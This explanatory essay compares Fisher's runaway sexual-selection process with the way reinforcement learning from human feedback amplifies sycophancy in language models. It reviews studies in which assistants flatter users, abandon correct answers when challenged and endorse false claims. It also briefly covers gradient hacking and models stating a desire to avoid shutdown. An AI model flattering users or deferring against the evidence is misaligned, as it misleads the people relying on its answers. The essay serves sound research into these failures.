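# Fisherian runaway as an analogy for sycophancy in language models trained on human feedback

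## Fisher's runaway process and its counterparts in RLHF

Fisherian runaway is a process in sexual selection in which a mating preference and the ornament it favours drive each other to extremes. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher sketched the idea in a 1915 essay and developed it in his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. It is one explanation for traits such as the peacock's tail, which uses energy, reduces agility and has no obvious survival benefit.

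The idea also has some appeal as an analogy for sycophancy in language models, the tendency to endorse or flatter a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. If people like agreement somewhat more than it deserves, training may exaggerate it, much as generations of choosy peahens may have exaggerated the peacock's tail. But Fisher's process requires more than a popular ornament, and how far the analogy holds depends on those other requirements.

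### Fisher's argument

Darwin explained bright plumage and long tails by female choice, but he did not explain why females should have such preferences. Lande and Arnold explain in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* (1985) that Fisher supplied a genetic mechanism by which these preferences could evolve, even in species where males contribute only their genes.

Fisher's runaway process can start when cocks with slightly longer tails also happen to be a little healthier. Hens that choose them have healthier chicks, so the preference spreads. Once many hens share it, a long tail also attracts more mates, an advantage unrelated to health. Tails can then keep lengthening past the point where they help survival, as long as the extra matings outweigh the extra deaths. A choosy hen's daughters inherit her preference, and she still has more grandchildren because her sons inherit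 the long tails that other hens prefer.

Fisher concluded that the male's tail and the female's preference for it would advance together exponentially, at a speed proportional to the distance already covered. This must stop eventually, most simply when heavily ornamented males die often enough to offset their success in mating. Fisher thought the stable period that followed would last far longer than the runaway itself, so a naturalist looking at living species should mostly find runaways that ended long ago.

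The runaway process depends on a statistical association between genes for preferring long tails and genes for growing them. In *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020) explain this association by comparison with a "greenbeard" gene, a hypothetical gene that gives its bearers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one. When a hen with the preference gene mates with a long-tailed cock, their chicks tend to inherit the preference gene from her and the tail gene from him. In the next generation, long-tailed cocks therefore carry the preference gene more often than chance would predict, and a hen that chooses one of them spreads that gene without any benefit to herself.

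In one of their simulations, the tail gene cut the survival of males with two copies by 20 per cent and started at a frequency of 5 per cent. When the preference gene started at 25 per cent, both genes spread. When it started at 15 per cent, both declined because long-tailed males did not gain enough extra matings to make up for their reduced survival. In both cases, the preference gene changed in frequency only because of selection on the tail gene.

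### Lande's equations and the condition for runaway

Russell Lande turned the verbal argument into a working mathematical model in 1981. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, lay it out with two moving quantities, the average ornament among males (z̄) and the average preference among females (ȳ). Lande assumed that many genes affect each trait, that every female mates, and that her choice of mate changes neither her survival nor the number of her young. Nothing selects for the preference directly. In each generation the averages change by

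Δz̄ = ½Gβ

Δȳ = ½Bβ

G is the ornament's genetic variance, roughly the heritable part of the differences among males. B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, which measures how strongly genes for long tails and genes for liking long tails occur together. β is the net force of selection on the ornament, counting both mating success and survival. The factor of ½ appears because only males express the ornament and only females express the preference.

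If G = 0.4, B = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the average ornament rises by ½ × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the average preference rises by ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The second equation has no separate term for selection on females, so if B were zero, the preference would stay the same while the ornament still rose.

Selection stops when β reaches zero, and this can happen at many places. For any average ornament, however costly, there is some strength of preference that exactly offsets the cost. These balance points form a line, and Lande and Arnold give it as

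ȳ = (α + ε)z̄ − αθ

where θ is the ornament size best for survival. For preferences that peak at some favourite male, α compares the breadth of female tolerance with the breadth of natural selection. It is small when females are fussy and predators are lenient. The other symbol, ε, depends on the kind of preference. It is 1 if each female has an absolute favourite, say a tail of 50 centimetres, whatever the males around her look like. It is 0 if her favourite is relative (5 centimetres longer than the average male) or open-ended (the longer the better).

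A population off the line moves, and the question is which way. The line is unstable, and the population runs away from it, if

B/G > α + ε

This follows from the two equations. The surplus is the amount by which the average female preference exceeds the preference needed to keep the ornament at its current size. When the ornament grows by one unit, the preference needed to sustain it rises by α + ε, while the average preference rises by B/G. If B/G is larger than α + ε, the surplus and β grow with each step, which makes the next step larger. If B/G is smaller, the surplus shrinks and the population settles at an equilibrium.

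With the numbers above, whether the population runs away depends on whether female preferences are relative or absolute. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, simulated values of α from 0.05 to 0.8, so α = 0.2 is a reasonable choice for illustration. B/G is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. With relative preferences, this is above the threshold of 0.2 and the population runs away, though slowly. If the squared width of female tolerance is 5, the surplus grows by 0.2 per cent a generation and doubles in about 350 generations. With absolute preferences, B/G is below the threshold of 1.2, so the same population loses almost 4 per cent of its surplus each generation and approaches the line.

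Runaway is therefore a special case of the Fisher process, and perhaps an uncommon one. Mead and Arnold suggest that stable outcomes may be usual in nature, because they need less extreme genetic values. A stable outcome can still produce a greatly exaggerated ornament, as they point out, so a spectacular tail is poor evidence of a runaway.

Lande also assumes that choosing a mate does not reduce the female's own fitness, and this assumption matters a great deal. A hen that spends days inspecting males may lose feeding time or be exposed to predators. When such harms cause selection on the preference, the line of balance points can shrink to a single point, sometimes one with no ornament and no preference. *Evolution of Female Preferences* (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press) reports that even slight direct selection moves the population along the line to whatever preference is best for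 the females' own immediate fitness.

This result reduced interest in Fisher's idea for some years, but it does not rule out runaways. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, found that runaways are less likely under direct selection but can still occur if female preference and male trait match closely enough among mated pairs. Runaways were especially likely with open-ended preferences, whereas with absolute preferences they required very large differences between females.

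### Good genes, sensory bias and the widowbird

An ornament can also grow because it carries information about the male. On the good-genes view, females prefer long tails because only vigorous males can grow and carry them, so the choice improves the chicks' overall health as well as the sons' mating success. Mead and Arnold argue that the genetic association behind the Fisher process forms wherever females choose by an ornament and both the preference and the ornament are heritable. They therefore call it misleading to present good genes and the Fisher process as rivals, as textbooks often do, and ask instead how much good genes add to the Fisher process. They report estimates that the addition is probably small, but treat the matter as unsettled.

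Sensory exploitation differs from Fisher's account in the origin of the preference, which exists before the ornament as a by-product of senses that serve another purpose. *The Evolution of Same-sex Sexual Behavior* gives foraging as an example of such a purpose. If female birds are drawn to red because ripe berries are red, a male with a red patch attracts their attention at once. The patch can then spread and grow without any change in the females' preference. This makes sensory exploitation the natural biological example of fixed-preference selection, in which a trait becomes exaggerated under a preference that does not change in response.

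The best-known field experiment on ornaments, Malte Andersson's study of the long-tailed widowbird in the Kenyan highlands, shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Males of this small bird have tails about half a metre long.

Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye's Stanford essay *Sexual Selection* (1988) describes how Andersson caught nine matched groups of four males. In each group he cut one male's tail short and glued the feathers to another male, making that tail some ten inches longer. He cut a third male's tail and glued it back at its normal length, to control for the operation itself, and gave the fourth only a leg band. He then counted the nests with eggs or young in each male's territory. Before the treatment, the four sets of males did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and the males with shortened tails the fewest.

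Competition between males was the obvious alternative, and Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, found no support for it: males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others did. So the females were choosing, and choosing by the tail. (He had no paternity tests, since DNA methods did not yet exist, so nests had to stand in for offspring.)

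Andersson's experiment covers one population in one breeding season. In Lande's terms, it measures part of β, the pull of female choice on the tail, but does not measure B. A Fisherian preference, a preference for healthy males or an old sensory bias would each produce these results, and Andersson says that the study could not address the adaptive reasons for the females' choice. To test for a runaway, a biologist would have to measure tails in fathers and preferences in their daughters, estimate B/G, and compare it with the threshold. Mead and Arnold list estimates of the genetic link between male traits and female preferences in guppies, sticklebacks, stalk-eyed flies and a few other animals. A positive link shows that the Fisher process is at work but does not show that it has run away.

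### How RLHF works

RLHF begins with a human rater comparing two or more answers that a language model wrote to the same prompt and marking which is better. The record contains the choice but usually not the reason, so it looks the same whether the rater picked an answer because it was correct or because it was flattering.

Developers then train a reward model on these records. This is a second network, often itself adapted from a language model, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual way of connecting numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

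1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If one response scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that it will be chosen. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Traits that regularly win comparisons therefore earn a higher score, and agreement with the user can be one of them.

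The last step is policy optimization. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers usually add a penalty that limits how far the policy moves from the base policy, which is the model before this stage. People don't have to look at the answers during this step, so the policy adapts to the reward model's estimate of what people like rather than to their own judgments.

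### Matching the parts

Few authors have applied Fisher's process to sycophancy by name, and the correspondences below are a reconstruction, not a published model.

| Part | In Fisher's process | In RLHF | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser | Females with a preference | Human raters, and the reward model trained on their choices | Good, though RLHF splits the role in two |
| Displayer | Males | The policy, through the answers it produces | Good |
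| Ornament | A long tail or bright plumage | Agreement and flattery beyond what accuracy supports | Good, if raters favour agreement for its own sake |
| Survival cost | Predators, hunger, lost agility | The penalty for leaving the base policy; lost reward for errors that raters notice | Partial |
| Inheritance | Chicks of choosy mothers and ornamented fathers carry genes for both traits | No built-in counterpart | Doubtful |

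Mate choice and reward models can share the same mathematics. In Lande's open-ended case, a female's tendency to mate with a male rises as e^(zy), where z is his ornament and y is her preference. If she meets two males, the odds that she chooses the first depend only on the difference between their ornaments, multiplied by y. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward equal to y times z. A reward model that gives a fixed bonus for each extra degree of agreement is therefore mathematically an open-ended chooser, the kind that Hall and colleagues found most prone to runaway.

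However, they are prone to it only if B is above zero, so the last row of the table may not hold. A peahen's choice shapes the next generation of peahens, whereas a rater's choice shapes the next version of the policy, which does not produce future raters. Developers commonly hold the reward model fixed during policy optimization, which means B = 0 in Lande's equations. B/G is then also zero, so it cannot exceed α + ε and no runaway can occur. For the row to hold, raters or reward models would have to develop a stronger preference for agreement because the models they judge had become more agreeable.

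An ornament can become extreme even if the preference for it never changes. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* restates Lande's result that, under relative preferences, the ornament settles at the survival optimum plus the average preference multiplied by the ratio of the strength of sexual selection to that of natural selection. With α = 0.2, that ratio is 5. Females who prefer males one unit above the current average therefore end up with males five units past the optimum, because the average they compare against keeps rising. Extreme flattery from a trained model would not by itself show runaway, just as the widowbird's tail does not.

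### Kidd's comparison with gradient hacking

The nearest published comparison, *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (2022) by the AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd, concerns a training failure other than sycophancy. Kidd asked whether the peacock's tail resembles gradient hacking, in which a model that has acquired its own goals interferes with the algorithm adjusting it, for instance by making its performance drop whenever a change threatens those goals.

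Kidd concludes that Fisherian runaway is not gradient hacking, because a gradient hacker would act on purpose and nothing in sexual selection picks the long tail on purpose. He also notes that the standard training algorithm has no population of competing individuals, and is probably less noisy than evolution and less likely to get stuck. He still treats runaway as an example of how local search can go wrong. Survival gives sparse, slow feedback about a male's quality, while a tail is visible at a glance, so selection comes to act on the tail as a proxy for quality. The tail then outweighs the quality it stood for, and smaller tails are selected against at every step, even though they are better for survival. Kidd therefore suggests making the outer pressure for what the designer wants stronger than any pressure the proxy can exert.

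That picture fits sycophancy reasonably well, with agreement as the visible proxy and good judgment as the quality that is hard to check. Kidd's post does not discuss sycophancy or human raters, though, so this comparison extends it.

A reader commenting on Kidd's post questioned where the positive feedback in Fisher's process comes from. If females currently favour a moderately long tail, the reader argued, a hen who wants attractive sons should choose a mate with a moderately long tail, or a slightly shorter one because long tails are dangerous, and this is negative feedback. Replies suggested that the positive feedback could come from a changing environment, or from a preference that continues for some generations through momentum.

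In Lande's model, no hen has to benefit from a stronger preference, because the average preference rises as a side effect of selection on males. Mead and Arnold warn that the game-theoretic approach, which looks for each hen's best choice given what the others do, fails for sexual selection when the outcome depends on genetic details. Here the detail is B, which has no ready counterpart in RLHF.

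## How a preference for agreement makes models more sycophantic

A preference for agreement can make a language model much more sycophantic even if the preference stays the same. This fixed-preference selection requires a chooser that favours agreement and a training process that turns that preference into the model's behaviour.

### Evidence that choosers favour agreement

In the founding study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants (two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2) on four tasks.

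The assistants gave more positive comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When users replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

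All five assistants were trained on human feedback, so the raters' preferences may have made them sycophantic, but the shared training doesn't prove it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also examined the raters' choices in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer when the other features were equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

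Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether an answer won a comparison, though not always the best. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so even an answer with the strongest feature would win only about 56 per cent of comparisons with otherwise equal answers. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

This analysis is observational, so agreeable answers might also be better in ways that the 23 features miss. Andersson dealt with the same problem in widowbirds by cutting and gluing their tails. In the study's nearest equivalent, Sharma and colleagues prepared competing answers to 266 common misconceptions. One answer agreed with the misconception as convincingly as possible, another corrected it without explanation, and a third corrected it and explained why it was wrong.

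The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Some of that margin probably arose because the model favoured detail, which the bare correction lacked. The model usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

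The sycophantic answers had an advantage because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The crowd-workers had no internet access and were judging answers to someone else's message. Some may have failed to spot a persuasive falsehood, and others may have shared the misconception and liked seeing it confirmed. Either kind of error leads training to reward the agreeable answer.

### How training amplifies the preference

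Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when a policy trains against such a reward. They start from the usual objective, reward minus a penalty for leaving the base policy. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart the two policies' distributions of answers are. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

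π_k(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(k·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and r is its reward. The optimization pressure k is larger when the penalty is weaker. The paper writes k as β, which is also Lande's symbol for selection on the ornament. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The ideal trained policy can give only the answers the base policy can give, but it gives them in different proportions. Its probability for each answer equals the base policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

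Suppose the base policy endorses a false claim 30 per cent of the time and corrects it the other 70 per cent, and that an endorsement earns one more unit of reward than a correction. The odds of endorsement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and each unit of pressure multiplies them by e, about 2.72.

| Optimization pressure (k) | Odds of endorsing the claim | Rate of endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 30% |
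| 1 | 1.16 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.17 | 76% |
| 3 | 8.61 | 90% |

The bonus for agreement is one unit throughout, which by the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to raters who choose the endorsement 73 per cent of the time. That is a stronger bias than Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. A 56 per cent preference corresponds to a bonus of only 0.24 units, which would raise the rate from 30 per cent to 35 per cent at a pressure of 1, 47 per cent at a pressure of 3, and 83 per cent at a pressure of 10. A slight bias among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency in the model if the training pressure is high enough and nothing else in the reward counteracts it.

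### The covariance and the mean gap

Real answers differ in many ways besides agreement, so their rewards vary within each group. Theorem 1 in the paper covers this general case. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Then

change in sycophancy = Cov(A, e^(k·r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's own answers. It is positive if answers that endorse the claim tend to have larger exponential weights than answers that correct it. With only two kinds of answer, the formula becomes

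change in sycophancy = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base policy's rate of endorsement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of endorsements and corrections. In the worked example at a pressure of 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 0.24, which takes the rate from 30 to 54 per cent.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no trait. It plays the same role as genetic variance, G, in Lande's first equation, although Shapira and colleagues do not discuss Lande. Selection has little effect if nearly all males have the same tail, or if nearly all answers take the same side. Shapira and colleagues point out that a base policy that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is therefore largely protected. But this protection weakens as the pressure increases. A policy that endorses the false claim 1 per cent of the time would do so only 3 per cent of the time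 at a pressure of 1, but 17 per cent at a pressure of 3.

When the pressure is weak, the exponential is close to a straight line, and the condition for sycophancy to rise on a prompt is simply that endorsements earn more reward on average than corrections do. Shapira and colleagues call the difference the mean reward gap. In the example the gap is 1, so a pressure of 0.1 should add about 0.1 × 0.21 × 1, or 2 percentage points.

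Average rewards can mislead a developer when the pressure is strong, because the exponential favours the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine endorsements in ten score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 5. Endorsements average only 0.5, so a pressure of 0.1 lowers the rate of sycophancy slightly, from 30 to 29 per cent. A pressure of 1 raises it to 71 per cent, because the charming endorsements then get most of the weight.

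The same logic holds for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If endorsements always outscore corrections, the result is an endorsement unless all N answers are corrections. If the base policy produces endorsements 30 per cent of the time, the chance of ending up with one is 51 per cent for two answers, 76 per cent for four and 94 per cent for eight. Only the ranking matters, so if the answers were otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.01 for endorsement would have the same effect as a bonus of 1.

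### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimization amplifies an existing gap in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons in which one answer endorses the user's false claim and the other corrects it. Comparisons between two endorsements or two corrections don't show how raters weigh agreement against truth.

Rater bias here is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that the endorsement wins. Log-odds are zero at a 50 per cent chance and positive above it. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, and the reward model has enough data to learn their preferences exactly, the mean reward gap is positive whenever this bias is positive. If the formula fits imperfectly, the result still holds as long as the bias is large enough compared with the error.

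Even if raters favour agreement in most comparisons, the gap may not be positive. Suppose that in nine mixed pairs out of ten, raters choose the endorsement 60 per cent of the time, but in the tenth the endorsement contains an obvious blunder and they choose it only 1 per cent of the time. Endorsements then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak optimization would therefore reduce sycophancy.

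A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from a politically balanced dataset, because the bias towards agreement favours whatever the user believes. That bias can be positive for prompts from both supporters and opponents of a policy.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may have this bias because an agreeable answer seems kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Raters may also favour answers that match their own opinions, which would reward agreement whenever they share the user's mistake. This second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so the paper conjectures that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models. That would be fairly easy to test by having the prompt's author and a stranger rate the same answers.

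### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to endorse the user's error in 64 and to correct it in the other 64. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models.

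The endorsements had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar across question sets and types of reward model, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

They then applied best-of-N to an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

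The match between prediction and result is partly expected, since the same reward scores define the tilt and select the answers. The prediction could still have failed, because the tilt came from answers by a different model that had been instructed to agree or disagree, while the answers it was used to predict were written without such instructions. The experiment starts with finished reward models, so it does not test the link from raters to reward. The best evidence for that link is still Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the preference data.

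The reward favoured correction on most prompts but agreement on a large minority. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on which prompts it trains on and how much the rewards for correction and agreement differ on each.

### Sycophancy without a chooser who likes it

Sycophancy can also grow when the reward includes no preference for agreement. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a reward that depended only on whether its final choice was correct. In five sets of runs, each prompt included an answer suggested by the user, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the set. A sixth set had no suggestions.

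They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Every question appeared twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, to show whether the model's choice changed with it. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The effect was near zero in models trained with less accurate suggestions or none.

The likely reason is that copying the suggestion was an easy way to be correct. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time may well be more accurate than a small model's own arithmetic. Answers that followed the suggestion were therefore correct more often, so training made them more common.

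Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to track how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

T is the average level of the trait, s is the amount of it in a particular answer, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The first term measures selection, and is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. The second measures transmission, which is any change in the trait within the answers themselves. For sycophancy the second term is zero, because an answer is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it.

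Suppose a model copies the suggestion half the time and calculates its own answer the other half. Copied answers are right 50 per cent of the time, and calculated answers are right 30 per cent of the time. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Before the rescaling, copied answers gain a factor of 1.05 on average, and calculated answers gain 1.03. The share of copied answers therefore rises from 50 to about 50.5 per cent, and this increase of half a percentage point is the selection term. If the two success rates stayed the same, a hundred such steps would raise the share to 87 per cent.

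Shapira and colleagues' first theorem is based on the same covariance. If ω is the exponential weight divided by Z, the selection term becomes their formula for the change in sycophancy. The formula applies whether the reward favours agreement directly or favours something else that happens to accompany agreement.

Soubki and colleagues call the indirect case *trait hitchhiking*: a trait that the reward does not explicitly target becomes more or less common because training shifts probability towards or away from answers that happen to have it. In their arithmetic runs, the Price equation's estimate of the total change in sycophancy was, on average across runs, within 0.033 of the measured change. This is good evidence that their sampling method works, but it does not show that they can predict sycophancy in advance, because the equation is true by definition. They describe it as a way to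 account for changes between saved versions of a model, not to forecast them.

They introduce the idea with Andersson's widowbirds, but the comparison is awkward because his experiment found that lengthening a male's tail won him more nests. Their other example, Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, fits better. Belyaev bred the foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Copying a suggestion in the arithmetic experiment is like the floppy ears, a side effect of selection for something else. Only flattery that raters enjoy is an ornament in the sense of this analogy, because it is selected directly, like the widowbird's tail.

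The experiment is also a narrow case of sycophancy. Following a source that is right 90 per cent of the time is sensible, and the model's mistake was to keep following it when every suggestion was wrong. But users are often right in ordinary conversations too, so a model rewarded for correct answers could learn to defer to them. Removing flattery from the preference data would not prevent this.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to supply measurements for comparing and testing them. Such measurements might help show how much sycophancy spreads because the reward favours agreement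 and how much because it hitchhikes on correct answers.

### Sycophancy before human feedback

Early evidence suggested that raters' preferences were not the only cause of sycophancy, because it did not appear to be rare in base models and then grow during RLHF. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions on politics, philosophy and language research, each preceded by a short biography that hinted at the user's views. Larger models matched those views more often, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, matched them on more than 90 per cent of the philosophy and language research questions.

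Perez and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF made little difference to sycophancy, which was already present in models trained without it. More RLHF did strengthen other behaviours, including some political opinions and a stated desire to avoid being shut down. They suggested that the models could have learned sycophancy from internet text, where people often talk to others who share their views. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence that sycophancy grows with model size than that RLHF produces it.

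The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist later disputed the finding about base models in a 2023 post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, after running a version of the test on OpenAI's models. But *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei et al., 2023) found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models increased with both size and instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of tasks and good responses, and doesn't need human comparisons between answers.

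These results may conflict less than they seem to. The companies trained their models on different text, so when given a biography followed by a question, one base model may continue with an agreeable reply while another continues the text as if it were an exam. RLHF also doesn't usually start from a base model, because developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning had probably contributed.

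Shapira and colleagues' formula applies to either kind of base model, since it requires only that some answers already agree with the user. It may also partly explain why Perez and colleagues saw so little effect from RLHF in their largest models. If a model already agrees 90 per cent of the time, a one-unit bonus at a pressure of 1 raises the rate only to 96 per cent, whereas the same bonus raises a rate of 30 per cent to 54 per cent. A flat result near the ceiling is therefore weak evidence that raters are indifferent to agreement, but it does mean that much of a model's sycophancy can come from sources other than the raters.

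## What limits the exaggeration

In Lande's model, tails stop getting longer over generations when long-tailed males lose as much through early death as they gain in extra matings. These deaths are part of selection, so they limit tail length even though peahens don't know that tails have become too long. Flattery has no such automatic limit in training. Bad advice may harm a user months later, but it lowers the model's reward only if a rater or reward model detects the problem when scoring the response. Other factors have to limit the exaggeration, and most act less directly than predation.

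### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as developers optimize harder against an imperfect reward model. This would have required a very large number of human ratings, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against one of the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

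The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, a pattern that Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. They found that two simple formulas describe the gain in gold score:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy. The constants α and β are fitted to the data and are unrelated to Lande's symbols. Roughly, α reflects how fast answers improve at the start, and β reflects how fast that improvement wears off.

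Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so each distance corresponds to a number of sampled answers, N.

| Distance (d) | Answers to choose from (N) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The best result comes from picking among about 148 answers. Picking among 22,000 does no better than picking among six, and picking among 24 million would eliminate the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

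In the reinforcement learning formula, log d grows more slowly than d, so the decline starts at a greater distance. With the same two constants, the peak would be at a distance of about 20. In practice the constants differ between the methods. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare the methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

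Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score.

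*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar patterns in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgments were used as the gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias's *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data raises the gain by only about 40 per cent.

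None of these studies measured sycophancy. Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they really want, and much of sycophancy comes from that mismatch. If raters like flattery, a gold model that stands in for them will score flattery highly too, and the gold score can keep rising as the answers get worse. Collecting more comparisons would only make the proxy reproduce the raters' bias more closely. The peak in the curve therefore limits only the flattery that raters dislike, such as embarrassingly heavy praise.

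Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza (2024) use the term "proxy failure" for both such cases in machine learning and the peacock's tail. They argue that selection on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal, although the failure is often partial.

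Kidd's account of the tail as a proxy for quality fits this description. In Lande's model, though, the tail need never have been a sign of anything, so there is no goal it could fail to track. Sycophancy is a clearer case, since developers want accurate and useful answers and use raters' approval as a proxy for them.

### Sycophancy does not always rise

Gao and colleagues' curves describe overall quality, but Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy itself. They applied best-of-N sampling to a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, using the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 answers to each prompt. As the number of answers grew, users' stated beliefs influenced the chosen answers less, and those answers repeated fewer of the users' mistakes about who wrote a poem.

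Sharma and colleagues also tracked Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning and got different results. As training went on, the model repeated more of users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether users said they liked the arguments.

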